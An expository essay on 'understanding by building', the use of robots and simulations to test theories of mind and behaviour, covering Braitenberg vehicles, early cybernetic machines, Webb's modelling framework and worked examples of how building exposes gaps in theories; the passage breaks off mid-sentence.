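# Understanding by Building: Robots and Simulations as Ways to Test Theories of Mind and Behaviour

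## What understanding by building means and where it came from

Researchers who use the synthetic method study a behaviour by building a system that ought to produce it, and then examining the system. Many of them call this "understanding by building". The system may be a simulation, meaning a computer program that represents a creature and its surroundings, or a robot that moves about in a real room. The creature or behaviour they want to explain is called the target. Targets have ranged from nematode worms and desert ants to human infants.

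The more usual way of studying a mind goes in the opposite direction, with a researcher observing an intact creature, collecting data and inferring what goes on inside. LibreTexts' *The Roots of Forward Engineering*, a textbook chapter on embodied cognitive science, calls this "reverse engineering". Psychologists typically use experimental results to divide an ability into smaller and smaller abilities, until they reach operations so basic that they need no further division. Forward engineering, the chapter's term for the synthetic method, starts with the basic operations. The researcher combines some of them, switches the result on and watches for surprising or complicated behaviour. Forward engineers therefore build the model first and get their data from its behaviour.

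One reason to build is that people who analyse behaviour tend to attribute too much of it to the creature and too little to its surroundings. Roboticists call this the frame of reference problem. Herbert Simon's example was an ant on a beach. The ant's path winds a great deal, but the winding may come from bumps in the sand, and the ant may be following a very simple rule. Someone who has built an artificial ant at least knows what mechanisms they put in it.

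In practice the contrast is less sharp, because a biologist who wants to explain a real ant has to start from data on ants and, at the end, compare the artificial ant's behaviour with that of real ants.

### From target to comparison

*Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?* (Webb, 2001) gives the clearest account of where the building fits. According to Barbara Webb, who has built robot crickets, the researcher selects a target from the world, forms a hypothesis about the mechanism behind its behaviour, and represents that hypothesis in something that can run. Webb calls this "simulation", using the word broadly to include equations and robots as well as programs. Running the simulation produces predicted behaviour, which the researcher compares with what the target does.

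Webb's own example is hearing. The target is the human cochlea, the coiled organ of the inner ear, together with people's ability to hear pitch. The hypothesis is that the physical properties of the basilar membrane, a strip of tissue in the cochlea, make hair cells at different positions along it respond to different sound frequencies. A researcher writes a program that represents those properties, then feeds it a range of artificial sounds. The strongest frequency in the output for each sound is taken as the model's prediction of the pitch people will hear. The researcher then plays the same sounds to people and asks what pitch they hear. If their answers differ from the model's predictions, the hypothesis is not sufficient to explain human pitch perception.

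Two other things feed into the chain, the source and the technology, and they are easy to confuse. The source is an existing body of ideas that suggested the hypothesis. For the cochlea this might be the Fourier transform, which splits a sound into its component frequencies. The technology is whatever the researcher uses to build a working model of the hypothesis. A computer can be used to model the cochlea, but Georg von Békésy, who first investigated the problem, used rubber. The computer causes particular confusion because it can be either. For psychologists who believe that the brain computes, it is a source. For those who only use it to do calculations quickly, it is a technology.

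A mismatch in the final comparison counts against the hypothesis, provided that the model represents it faithfully, but a match shows only that the mechanism could produce the behaviour, since quite different mechanisms can behave alike. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, and it arises with nearly every machine in the history of the method.

### A vehicle with two light sensors

The method's best-known examples come from *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984), a book by the neuroscientist and cyberneticist Valentino Braitenberg. According to the course chapter *Braitenberg Vehicles*, he had been studying structures in animal brains and came to see them as pieces of computing machinery. The book describes fourteen imaginary vehicles of growing complexity. They are thought experiments, but Shalizi notes in a review of the book that anyone could build them, and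 that people built very similar devices in the 1940s and 1950s.

A numerical example helps explain the simple ones. Suppose a small cart has a light sensor at each front corner and a wheel on each side, with a separate motor for each wheel. Each sensor reads from 0 in the dark to 1 in the brightest light. With a lamp ahead and to the left, the left sensor reads 0.8 and the right reads 0.4. Each motor turns its wheel at 10 centimetres per second times the reading it receives.

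With straight connections, each sensor drives the wheel on its own side. The left wheel runs at 8 centimetres per second and the right wheel at 4, so the cart turns right, away from the lamp. With crossed connections, each sensor drives the opposite wheel. The left wheel then runs at 4 and the right wheel at 8, so the cart turns left, towards the lamp. The rate of turning is the difference between the wheel speeds divided by the distance between the wheels. If the wheels are 10 centimetres apart, the cart turns at 4/10 = 0.4 radians per second in both cases, or about 23 degrees per second.

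What happens next also depends on the wiring. As the crossed cart turns towards the lamp, its two readings draw together. At 0.7 and 0.6 it is turning by only 6 degrees per second, and when the readings are equal it drives straight on. Let θ be the angle between the cart's heading and the lamp. For small angles the difference between the readings is roughly kθ, where k depends on the sensors. If g is the motor's speed per unit of reading and d the distance between the wheels, then, leaving out the effect of the cart's own forward motion, the crossed cart obeys

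dθ/dt = −(gk/d) θ

and any error in its heading shrinks. For the straight cart the minus sign becomes a plus, and any error grows. A straight cart that points exactly at the lamp will run into it, but the smallest deviation sends it off to one side.

In two further vehicles, light slows the motors down. *Biologically Inspired Navigation Primitives* sorts the four vehicles by whether their connections are straight or crossed and whether light increases or decreases motor speed. If a motor now runs at 10 centimetres per second in the dark and light reduces that speed by 10 times the sensor reading, the same lamp gives the following speeds.

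| Connections | Effect of light on the motor | Left wheel (cm/s) | Right wheel (cm/s) | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Speeds it up | 8 | 4 | Right, away from the lamp |
| Crossed | Speeds it up | 4 | 8 | Left, towards the lamp |
| Straight | Slows it down | 2 | 6 | Left, towards the lamp |
| Crossed | Slows it down | 6 | 2 | Right, away from the lamp |

Braitenberg gave the vehicles psychological names, although each contains only two wires. He called the first "fear" because it veers away from lights and slows down in the dark. He called the second "aggression" because it speeds up as it heads for the light, and the third "love" because it slows to a halt in front of the lamp.

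The table also shows why it is hard to work backwards from behaviour to circuit. Two different circuits turn the cart towards the lamp, so an observer who recorded only the direction of the turn could not tell them apart. The observer would need to think of measuring the cart's speed on approach as well. A circuit with a few hundred wires would be far harder to work out than these, which have only two.

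Braitenberg proposed a "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". According to the notes to a Lisp simulator of his vehicles, titled *Braitenberg Vehicles*, this means that guessing an internal structure from behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that produces the behaviour. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes a related remark that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

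The law is convincing when the inventor wires something up and accepts whatever behaviour results, but it is less obviously true when someone has fixed the target behaviour in advance. A cart that approaches lamps is easy to invent, but making it approach them as a particular species of moth does, at the same speeds and with the same mistakes, means searching through many possible circuits with the moth's behaviour as a guide, so invention becomes difficult too.

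### What the early machines were for

The idea predates robots and computer simulations. Giambattista Vico, an eighteenth-century Italian philosopher, believed that the Latin words for "true" (*verum*) and "made" (*factum*) had the same meaning, and concluded that people can understand only what they have made. LibreTexts treats this as the philosophical root of forward engineering. The fit is slightly awkward, because Vico applied the principle to things humans had made, such as the law, and humans did not make ants. On Vico's principle, someone who knows every detail of a robot ant understands the robot, but still needs Webb's final comparison to understand the ant.

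An early machine in this line followed light. The physiologist Jacques Loeb had become famous around 1900 for his work on how symmetrical lower animals orient themselves to light, which *Chemical Machines and Action Systems* (Cordeschi, 2002) describes as carefully documented. Loeb explained these movements, or tropisms, without mentioning what the animal might want or feel. In his account, light on one side of the body sets off stronger chemical reactions on that side, so the muscles on the two sides pull unequally and the animal turns until both sides receive the same light.

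By 1915 the American inventor John Hays Hammond Jr. had a three-wheeled box that worked on the same plan. Two selenium cells behind large lenses served as its eyes. Light on either cell started the driving motor, and light on one cell alone also switched on an electromagnet, which turned the steering wheel until the shaded cell came into the light. A person with a torch could lead the box around a room. Loeb was delighted with it and argued that there was no more reason to credit lower animals with sensations of brightness than to credit Hammond's box with them. The box shows that following a light requires no sensation, but since it has no muscles, it can't show that a moth's muscles work as Loeb supposed.

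Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, wanted to prove that learning needs no living tissue. William McDougall disagreed, and maintained that nobody could build a machine whose behaviour changed through memory. *The Discovery of the Artificial* (Cordeschi, 1991) describes the device that Hull and a young chemist, H. D. Baernstein, announced in 1929. It imitated Pavlov's conditioned dogs, with a lamp standing for saliva. One push-button, standing for food, lit the lamp at once. Another, standing for a bell, did not light it at first. Pressing the bell button for a couple of seconds warmed a tube of toluene and mercury, and the rising mercury closed a contact. If someone then pressed the food button, current passed through that contact and warmed a second tube, whose mercury connected the bell button to the lamp. After that, the bell button lit the lamp by itself.

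At least once, the device also produced the right behaviour for the wrong reason. Hull was interested in redintegration, in which an animal that has learnt to respond to two signals together later responds to either one alone. The machine appeared to do this, because after training with two bell buttons pressed at the same time, each button lit the lamp on its own. Cordeschi notes, however, that the second button could have come to light the lamp even if it had not been used in the training. The wiring diagram shows this, and an experimenter studying a dog would have had no such diagram. A later circuit by Hull and the engineer Robert Krueger reproduced the effect better.

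In 1935 the psychologist Douglas Ellson continued this work with an iron pendulum hung among three electromagnets. The magnet Ellson had chosen as the goal grew stronger, and the others grew weaker. Over repeated trials the pendulum came to swing straight to the goal, and Ellson recorded the trials in the same form as one of Hull's tables. Cordeschi suggests that this may be the first detailed match between an organism and an artificial model. That seems generous, since Hull's table gave calculated values for a hypothetical organism. Ellson had checked that a mechanism could do what the theory predicted, but had not yet compared it with real rats.

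Thomas Ross, an electrical engineer, gave the most careful statement of the idea in this period. With the psychologist Stevenson Smith, he built a three-wheeled machine that ran through a maze of twelve forks. On its first run it entered every blind alley, and a rotating disk with twelve tabs recorded the result at each fork. On its second run it made no mistakes, which is better than one would expect of an animal. Ross argued in 1938 that people can be fairly confident they understand a mechanism once they have built it. But he thought his machine proved only that a machine could learn a maze, and that other sorts of machine might learn one too. He also thought people persistently made the mistake of supposing that the builder was claiming to have copied the brain. Much of the later debate about robot models repeats these points.

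In Britain the psychologist Kenneth Craik took up Hull's approach and contrasted the "analytic" study of the mind, through the nervous system, with a "synthetic" one, through artificial models. The cyberneticists who followed studied control and communication in animals and machines. One of their machines, W. Ross Ashby's Homeostat of 1948, kept changing its internal state until it settled into a stable balance with its surroundings. It let Ashby study kinds of feedback that nobody could then analyse mathematically. But it had so many potential states that an experimenter could not tell what its circuit was at a given moment without taking it apart, which makes it an exception to Vico's principle that people understand what they make.

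William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, used as few parts as possible to see how much lifelike behaviour two or three simple reflexes could produce. His "tortoises", built from war-surplus parts and old clocks at the end of the 1940s, had two valves, two motors, a light cell that turned with the steering, and a shell that closed a contact when it bumped into something. Boden describes the rules in *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*. In the dark, the drive motor ran at half speed and the steering motor at full speed, so the machine wandered. In moderate light, the steering stopped and the machine drove ahead. In strong light, the steering started again at half speed and the machine veered off. (According to LibreTexts, the steering was slow in dim light and twice as fast in bright light, but in both accounts it stopped only in between.) A bump cut off the signal from the light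 cell for a few moments while the machine worked itself free.

This produced a surprising range of behaviour. With a lamp hidden behind an obstacle, a tortoise blundered about until it got clear, then approached the lamp and circled it. With two lamps, it visited one and then the other. In front of a mirror, it jigged back and forth because the reflection of its own pilot light attracted it and contact with the glass repelled it. Grey Walter remarked that an observer who saw this in an animal might accept it as evidence of "some degree of self-awareness", which shows how much an observer can read into a few reflexes.

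Boden reports that most scientists dismissed the tortoises as toys for nearly thirty years, partly because journalists had enjoyed them so much and partly because Grey Walter never wrote up the theory behind them at length.

### From programs to robots

Meanwhile, the digital computer had become another tool for the method. From the mid-1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at first with Clifford Shaw, wrote programs that proved theorems in logic and solved puzzles, and offered them as theories of how people do the same. Newell and Simon wanted to show that operations on symbols are enough to account for human problem solving, and tested this by comparing a program's steps with what people reported when they thought aloud. *Steps toward the synthetic method* counts this "information-processing psychology", along with the work of the cyberneticist Donald MacKay, among the tradition's early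 theories of human thought. Domenico Parisi later took the idea that a program can be a theory much further.

For about three decades, researchers mainly used computer programs to test theories of mind and behaviour. Then, around 1990, many who wanted to explain behaviour went back to building robots.

Part of the reason was that the work had become feasible. According to Boden, electronics were too primitive until the late 1980s for anyone to explore what Grey Walter's tortoises implied. Webb adds that biologists had by then learnt much more about the nervous mechanisms behind particular animal behaviours, which gave researchers detailed hypotheses to build into robots.

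The other part was an argument that programs had left out the problems of acting in the real world. Logic and chess suit a computer because they are already expressed in symbols. Pfeifer and Gomez note in *Interacting with the real world* that a chess position has a precisely defined state, whereas an animal in a field has limited information about its surroundings, which it can only partly predict and which change whether or not it acts. A programmer who simulates the animal also has to simulate the field, and so decides beforehand what there is to sense. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, was the best-known critic of relying on simulated worlds.

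Brooks built his own robots to prove that a machine can act sensibly in ordinary surroundings without a central model of the world. Their controllers, the programs that turn sensor readings into motor commands, had several layers. Each layer linked some sensing fairly directly to some action, and certain layers could override others. Brooks called this the subsumption architecture. Grey Walter's tortoises had a simple version, in which responses to touch overrode responses to light, and Boden finds an equivalent analysis in a manuscript he left unpublished around 1961.

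The whole change came to be represented by embodiment, the idea that behaviour depends on the body and its physical contact with the surroundings, as well as on the brain or controller. This is a stronger claim than that a creature needs some kind of body. For example, if the two light sensors on Braitenberg's straight-wired cart swap corners, each still wired to the same motor, the body changes but the controller does not. The cart that drove away from the lamp now drives towards it.

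Pfeifer and Gomez give more striking examples, in which a machine's shape and materials do work that a controller would otherwise have to do. The passive dynamic walker is a pair of mechanical legs that walks down a slope without a motor or controller. Its wide, shaped feet, soft heels and swinging arms keep it upright, though only on slopes of certain angles. A robot called Stumpy, which has springy feet and a weighted beam across the top, can walk, turn on the spot and move sideways with just two powered joints.

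Pfeifer and Gomez also claim that true intelligence always requires interaction with a real physical and social environment. Their examples support a narrower claim about walking, hopping and reaching for a cup. Newell and Simon's programs proved theorems without a body.

Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier gave the approach its slogan, "understanding by building", in the textbook *Understanding Intelligence* (1999). In *New Robotics*, Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard credit Braitenberg with the term "synthetic". They describe a researcher building a model of something, such as how an insect walks or how babies learn to make distinctions, and then extracting general principles from the model, which can be a computer simulation or a robot.

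### Three aims that share the method

Pfeifer and colleagues name three goals for this kind of robotics: making useful artefacts, understanding natural systems, and finding general principles of intelligent behaviour. The same machine can serve more than one goal. Loeb used Hammond's light-follower to support an argument about animals, and Hammond also applied its principle to a torpedo that would steer towards an enemy who tried to interfere with its controls. But success at one goal is not evidence of success at another.

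A researcher who builds a machine to explain an animal judges it by comparing it with that animal. Webb sets two conditions for counting a machine as a biorobotic model. It must be a physical thing in direct contact with the world, and its builder must be trying to address a biological hypothesis. These conditions exclude much of the work that is labelled biological. Webb contrasts a robot tuna, built to test hypotheses about how fish swim, with a robot whose fin movements came from close study of the black bass but whose builders were not mainly testing an explanation of the bass. Builders of the second kind can replace a fin with something that works better, but a biologist who did so would no longer be modelling the fish. Webb calls this difference biological relevance, the first of seven dimensions for comparing models.

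Engineering has the easiest test, since a machine either does the job at a bearable cost or it doesn't.

General principles are the hardest to test. One that Pfeifer and colleagues propose is "cheap design", the rule that a good design exploits the physics of the place where it has to work, as a wheeled robot exploits flat office floors. It is hard to think of an animal or a robot that would refute this rule, though it sounds right. Pfeifer and Gomez suggest evolving bodies and controllers together through repeated selection and random variation. If the principles appeared in the results without anyone having put them there, that would count in the principles' favour. Their example is a set of block-pushing creatures that grow from a single cell in a virtual world with simulated physics. Any principles these creatures come to exploit are therefore, in the first place, principles of the programmed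 physics.

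## Why a working system forces a theory to be explicit and complete

People who build a machine, whether to explain an animal, do a job or find general principles, expect to learn something that a description would not have taught them. They usually call this benefit "rigour" or "precision", but these words cover four different claims: that building removes ambiguity from a theory, exposes its missing parts, reveals unforeseen consequences, and makes its parts consistent with one another. People treat these claims as one because a single project can do all four things, but the case for some is much stronger than for others.

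### What people expect to gain

The safest claim is that building a working system removes ambiguity from a theory. Webb points out that a simulation will not run until someone has specified every component and process in it. Two psychologists can agree that rehearsal strengthens a memory while picturing different processes, but a programmer has to choose one of them to simulate.

Some philosophers hold that to explain an ability is to describe the mechanism behind it, and they call a description with gaps a "mechanism sketch". Because a sketch can easily look finished on paper, Miłkowski's *Reverse Engineering in Cognitive Science* treats a working replica as a check on completeness. It borrows the philosopher Fred Dretske's maxim that if you can't make it, you don't know how it works. The converse doesn't follow, since someone may build a thing without understanding it. Failure to build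 it may mean that the builder has missed part of the mechanism, or just that they lack the technology.

Marc Raibert, who worked on running and hopping machines, especially valued "the rigor required to build physical machines that actually work". A drawing of a leg can leave out how the leg keeps its balance, but a hopping machine built from that drawing falls over. Raibert also argued that an animal and a machine that perform similar tasks must solve similar problems. Balasubramaniam and Feldman dispute this in a commentary printed with Webb's article. They argue that the nervous system assembles muscles and joints differently for each task, as when the same arm throws, catches or grasps, whereas most conventional robots use one control scheme for everything. They add that aircraft exploit the same aerodynamics as birds, yet biologists have learned little from them about how a bird's nervous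 system controls flight. The objection does not affect Raibert's point about rigour, but it does mean that a machine can be complete as a machine and still lack whatever the animal uses.

A theory stated only in words can have consequences that nobody foresaw. Webb quotes the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith's complaint that biology is full of "verbal assertions that some mechanism will generate some result, when in fact it won't". In psychology, a common and plausible-sounding explanation of how people keep a short list in mind is that the memories fade and silently repeating the items restores them. Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2015), in *Rehearsal in serial recall*, argued that repetition may not work this way, because each round can introduce mistakes that the next round repeats and adds to. They concluded that an appeal to rehearsal explains little unless a quantitative model supports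 it.

A mechanism sometimes produces a result that nobody built into it. When people draw curves, the speed of the hand depends on how sharply the line bends, a regularity known as the 2/3 power law. Stefan Schaal and Dagmar Sternad wanted to know whether the nervous system explicitly encodes this law. As Webb describes the study, they drove the joints of a seven-jointed robot arm with simple sine waves, whose sizes and timings they had estimated from people making the same drawings. They had not programmed the law into the arm, but its movements followed it for small patterns and departed from it for large ones, as people's movements do. The departures came from the geometry that turns joint angles into hand positions.

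The claim people mention least is that a working system forces a theory to be consistent. Blake Hannaford and colleagues, who built a robot replica of the human arm, said they preferred a physical model to a computer simulation because it enforced "self consistency among co-ordinate systems, units and kinematic constraints" (limits on how connected parts can move). Suppose a researcher combines one laboratory's muscle model with another's reflex model, and one measures the elbow's angle in degrees and the other in radians. A command to bend by 1.5 radians, about 86 degrees, then bends the simulated elbow by 1.5 degrees. If the researcher makes the same mistake when simulating the sense of joint position, the two errors can cancel and the output will look correct. A metal elbow has only one angle at a time, and anyone watching can see that the hand is in the wrong place.

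### One sentence about scent

People often explain how an animal finds food with a rule like "turn towards the side where the scent is stronger". To run this seemingly complete rule on a cart like Braitenberg's, with smell sensors in place of light sensors, someone has to make at least eleven further decisions.

| Decision | Where it comes from | Choice made here |
|---|---|---|
| What to compare | The rule | Left side with right side |
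| Which way to turn | The rule | Towards the higher reading |
| How to sample the two sides | The builder | Two fixed sensors, read together (one swinging nose would also do) |
| Sensor spacing | The builder | 4 cm |
| What counts as "stronger" | The builder | The difference between the readings, not their ratio |
| Threshold | The builder | Ignore differences of 1 unit or less |
| Sampling rate | The builder | Once a second |
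| Size of turn | The builder | 30 degrees |
| Forward speed | The builder | 5 cm per second |
| Equal or nearly equal readings | The builder | Drive straight on |
| No scent at all | The builder | Drive straight on |

The cart is now in a smooth gradient, where the scent rises by 1 unit per centimetre towards the north. It starts out heading 70 degrees east of north, with the midpoint between its sensors where the level is 20 units. If θ is the angle between its heading and north, the left sensor is 2 sin θ centimetres further north than the midpoint and the right sensor is the same distance further south, so their readings differ by 4 sin θ. Every second the cart takes its readings, turns about the midpoint if it needs to, and drives 5 centimetres.

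| Second | Heading (east of north) | Left reading | Right reading | Difference | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70° | 21.9 | 18.1 | 3.8 | Turn left 30° |
| 2 | 40° | 25.1 | 22.5 | 2.6 | Turn left 30° |
| 3 | 10° | 29.1 | 28.4 | 0.7 | Straight on |
| 4 | 10° | 34.0 | 33.3 | 0.7 | Straight on |

From then on the cart keeps going 10 degrees to the east of north. It climbs the gradient without ever pointing straight up it.

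The design also has unwanted results. The difference between the readings falls below 1 unit whenever the cart points within about 14 degrees of north or south. A cart that starts out facing within that range of south detects too small a difference to make it turn, so it drives away from the scent for good. This happens for about one starting direction in twelve. The choices also interfere with each other. With sensors 1 centimetre apart, the difference can never exceed 1 unit, so a cart with the same threshold cannot turn at all. If the builder had required one reading to be 10 per cent higher than the other, instead of 1 unit higher, the cart could no longer steer once the level passed 42 units.

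Anyone could have worked this out with a pencil, but few people would think of doing so for a rule that sounds right.

### Two small pizzas or one large one

Guest and Martin (2021) argue in *How Computational Modeling Can Force Theory Building in Psychological Science* that building computational models forces psychologists to analyse, specify and formalise intuitions that they would otherwise never examine. They call the result "open theory". They think that psychologists undervalue such models, and that whether researchers model their theories or only analyse data is one of the most divisive issues in the field.

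Their example is a choice between one 18-inch pizza and two 12-inch pizzas. The single pizza is more food, although two sound like more to many people. If N is the number of pizzas and R the radius of each, the amount of food, measured by surface area, is NπR². The 18-inch pizza has an area of π × 9² ≈ 254 square inches, and the two 12-inch pizzas have a combined area of 2 × π × 6² ≈ 226 square inches. The single pizza is therefore larger by 28 square inches, or 12.5 per cent.

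Guest and Martin distinguish a theory from its specification (here, the formula) and its implementation (the program that calculates it). Most of the gain comes from writing the specification. Anyone who writes down NπR² has to decide what "more food" means, and can see at once that doubling the number of pizzas adds less food than doubling their radius.

The formula still assumes that the pizzas are equally thick and that every part is equally good to eat. For someone who leaves a 1-inch rim of crust, the large pizza's lead grows to 28 per cent. For someone who likes the crust best, the length of the edge may be a better measure, and the two small pizzas have more of it, 75 inches to 57. Geometry can't settle which of these measures people have in mind when they order. To explain what people choose, a psychologist might even need a model that gets the area wrong, since people apparently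 get it wrong too.

### When the builder fills the gaps

The cart's program specified everything, but nine of its eleven decisions were implementation details, which the model needed in order to run but which had nothing to do with the theory. Webb notes that this is normal, because making a hypothesis precise usually means elaborating or simplifying it in ways that may have no theoretical justification. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby used this to distinguish theories from models, since only a theory is intended to be true in every statement.

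This is the main weakness in the argument from explicitness. The original sentence about scent was visibly vague. Turning it into exact code hides the vagueness, because a reader can no longer tell which lines the theorist believes and which ones a programmer added to stop the program from crashing.

Roberts and Beal (2009), in *Enhancing Methodological Rigor for Computational Cognitive Science*, give the example of Soar, a long-running program that researchers use to model thought in general. Until 2004, all versions of Soar relied only on if-then rules. This design could have been a claim that the brain has only such rules, a reasonable approximation of what the brain has, or just a convenient tool. Richard Cooper tried to work out Soar's theoretical commitments from its history, treating whatever had stayed the same across versions as central. Roberts and Beal reply that programmers may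 keep a feature for engineering reasons.

They find the same uncertainty in a much smaller program, Joshua Tenenbaum's model of a number game. Players see a few numbers between 1 and 100 and judge which other numbers belong with them. The program favours rules that fit the numbers without allowing many others. For example, 10, 30 and 70 fit both "multiples of 10", which allows 10 numbers, and "multiples of 2", which allows 50. If each number is drawn independently, the chance of getting those three is 1 in 1,000 under the narrower rule and 1 in 125,000 under the wider one, so the evidence favours the narrower rule by 125 to 1. The program calculates a probability for every candidate rule. Each player might also consider every rule, or players might consider only a few and still show the same preference. The program fits both theories, and Tenenbaum had compared it with averages over many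 players, which don't show what any one player was doing.

Cooper and Guest (2014) give the same warning in their title, *Implementations are not specifications*. They agree that modellers should make their programs freely available, but having the program does not give a reader the theory.

The 2018 article *The effect of processing load on loss of information from short-term memory* objects that the harm done by rehearsal does not hold for all models in which memories fade, and may be a property of the particular program that Lewandowsky and Oberauer used. If so, their simulation refuted only one way of completing the verbal theory. Maynard Smith's point still holds, because the people who trusted rehearsal to work had not shown that it would. But "in fact it won't" is also a claim about a particular mechanism, and it needs checking in the same way.

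### Separating the theory from its additions

The easiest remedy is for builders to say which parts they added. Roberts and Beal want authors to divide every model into "core tenets", the parts they put forward as a theory of the mind, and "ad hoc residuals", the rest. They also want authors to separate the core tenets they would give up only as a last resort from those open to revision as data come in. The table of decisions for the scent cart is a crude version of this. Such labels would have saved Cooper from having to work out the divisions in Soar himself. However, the labels only record what the builder believes, and a builder can easily be wrong about which details affect the result.

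Changing the details is a better test. With no threshold, the cart swings for ever between 10 degrees east of north and 20 degrees west. With the original threshold and turns of 50 degrees, it swings between 20 degrees east and 30 degrees west. With a threshold of 3 units and the original turns, it settles 40 degrees off course. In each case it still gains between 3.8 and 4.8 centimetres northwards for every 5 it drives, so the climbing doesn't depend on the exact settings, but the zigzag does. If a real animal and the model both zigzag towards food, a biologist should therefore not count the resemblance as evidence for the rule.

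Testing every possible design is impractical with a real cart. With only three options for each of the builder's nine decisions, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 different carts. A computer can simulate them all quickly, but on a real cart someone has to move the sensors by hand for every change in their spacing.

A more ambitious method is to build several models that have nothing in common except the theory. For the number game, Roberts and Beal suggest replacing Tenenbaum's measure of fit with its square root, adding more candidate rules, or replacing the probability calculations with a library of remembered examples. If the preference for simple rules that fit well is what matters, every version should give roughly the same pattern of answers. The square-root version would still favour "multiples of 10" in the example above, but by about 11 to 1 instead of 125 to 1. If a feature assumed to be an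 implementation detail, such as a fixed list of candidate rules, turned up in every version that worked, it would probably belong in the theory. Roberts and Beal proposed these alternatives but did not report running them.

Webb cites a related argument by the ecologist Richard Levins that a result common to several inaccurate models is "robust" against the inaccuracies of each one. This holds only for inaccuracies that differ between the models. All 19,683 scent carts operate in a smooth gradient, so nobody would learn from their agreement that the smoothness mattered. It turned out to matter when researchers tried a rule of this kind on a robot lobster in flowing water.

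The last remedy is to investigate the missing details. The psychologist Nico Frijda complained in 1967 that a complete simulation always requires more detail than anyone knows, so its builder has to make ad hoc additions. Miłkowski replies that researchers can treat each addition as a hypothesis and test it separately. For the scent rule, a biologist could measure how far apart the animal's smell organs are and find the smallest difference in scent that makes it turn. Webb reports that Roger Quinn and Roy Ritzmann had to do this kind of work when they built a robot based on the cockroach, making detailed observations of how cockroaches move and of their nervous systems. This is probably the strongest of the replies, because it replaces the builder's ad hoc addition with a measurement of the animal.

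James Bower and Christof Koch, also quoted by Webb, warned that an experiment to prove or disprove a model can take years, and that the modeller can then rescue the model with a slight change. Miłkowski accepts a version of this problem. He grants that two models of the same theory can contradict each other because of what their builders added, and that one of them can fail without the theory being wrong.

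### Which of the benefits need a body

Writing a theory as a program is enough to remove ambiguity, and for the pizzas a line of algebra was enough. A program also exposes many of the theory's missing parts. The cart's software, for example, could not run until someone had chosen a turning angle. But the programmer decides how much the program has to cover. One line of code can supply the simulated cart's distance from the nearest wall, whereas a robot needs a sensor that can measure it. This was the sort of rigour Raibert had in mind.

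Programs are also very good at revealing unforeseen consequences, provided they follow from something written down. Finding the 14-degree blind spot behind the scent cart required no hardware. Hannaford's argument about consistency has some force, but less than it first appears to, because a programmer can attach a unit to every quantity and have the computer reject a sum of degrees and radians. Physical impossibilities, such as two parts occupying the same space, are harder to catch in a simulation unless someone has thought to forbid them.

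Giving a model a body doesn't help with the problem of implementation details, and it adds new details. The builder of a robot animal may use wheels where the real animal has legs, or an electronic gas sensor where the animal has antennae, and has to defend those choices as well.

A physical body can add something as small as a mismatch between two sensors. The simulated cart's two sensors were identical. Suppose that on a real cart the left sensor reads 1.2 units too high. At 10 degrees east of north, where the simulated cart drove straight on, the measured difference is now 1.9 units instead of 0.7, so the real cart turns left once more and points 20 degrees west of north. There the true difference of −1.4 and the error of 1.2 nearly cancel, so the cart keeps that heading from then on. A programmer could add this fault to the simulation with one line of code, but only after someone had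 noticed that real sensors have it.

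## Theories expressed as simulations

Some researchers think that a theory of behaviour does not need real sensors and motors. Domenico Parisi, a former director of the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies in Rome, built simulated creatures with his group and regarded each creature's program as a theory in itself.

Parisi (2013), in *Robotic Societies and Law*, begins by arguing that words stay unclear however carefully people define them, because definitions consist of more words. Scientists can therefore draw different predictions from the same theory. Suppose that, according to a theory, fear stops an animal from eating. One scientist expects the animal to stop only while it can see the predator, and another expects it to go without food for another hour after the predator leaves. Whichever the animal does, one of them can say that the theory passed the test. A theory written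 as a program has to specify how long the fear lasts, and its predictions are whatever the simulated animal does.

Parisi adds that the program will produce both the predictions its author likes and those its author dislikes. That is true of any single run, but authors still choose which runs to make and which to publish.

Once the theory runs, Parisi treats it as a laboratory. People may behave differently in a bare room with an experimenter watching than they normally do, and social scientists can do very few experiments of any kind. In a simulation, the researcher can change any variable and start again. The Rome group studied fear this way, with a cleaner comparison than anyone could set up with animals such as rabbits. Two populations of simulated robots looked for food where a predator sometimes appeared. Both could see the predator, but one also had "emotional neurons", which became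 active at the sight of it and stayed active for a while after it had gone out of view. The robots with these neurons kept running for longer, and the predator killed fewer of them.

The word "laboratory" can mislead, though. In *In Defense of the Abstracted Animat*, Bullock insists that models always belong to the "world of ideas" and warns against treating them as a source of data on real systems that are hard to study. By that standard, the predator experiment tested what follows from a theory of fear, and finding out whether lingering fear keeps real rabbits alive would still require studying rabbits.

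### A body inside the computer

Parisi calls these creatures robots even though they exist only as programs. He explains in *Future Robots* (2014) that human beings are primarily bodies, so a working theory of them needs a body too. He distinguishes "humanoid robots", which are products and have to be physical machines because people will buy and use them, from "human robots", which are theories and only have to reproduce what scientists know about people. Parisi thinks a simulated body in simulated surroundings can do this. He wanted human robots to have hearts, lungs and hormones as well as brains, and to inherit genes, grow up and eventually die, which would be very hard to achieve with a physical machine.

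Parisi's argument holds only if the physics the programmer left out does not affect the behaviour being studied. His group could check this when it moved controllers from simulation to real robots.

Parisi also preferred building one very simple robot that shows many phenomena, and adding detail later, to building a separate, fairly realistic robot for each phenomenon. His reason was that the same person sees, remembers, talks, gets hungry and lives in a family. There is also a statistical argument for this strategy. Suppose that one in ten of the mechanisms a programmer might try can reproduce how people sort objects, one in ten how they choose between food and water, and one in ten how they learn words. If the three are independent, only one mechanism in a thousand can reproduce all three, which leaves far fewer rival explanations.

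Much of the group's work looks more like the first strategy. The robots that flee from a predator, the robots that get thirsty and the robots that choose mates come from separate simulations, with different sets of neurons. For legal behaviour, Parisi mostly had a list of questions, such as whether selfishness is inherited or learned.

### Round food and angular poison

In one of the group's simplest simulations, the robots live among roundish objects, which are food, and angular objects, which are poison. Each robot's controller is a neural network with three layers. Visual neurons respond to the shape of the object in view and pass their activity to internal neurons, which pass it to motor neurons. The motor neurons move the robot towards or away from the object. Every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that determines how strongly one neuron excites or inhibits the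 next.

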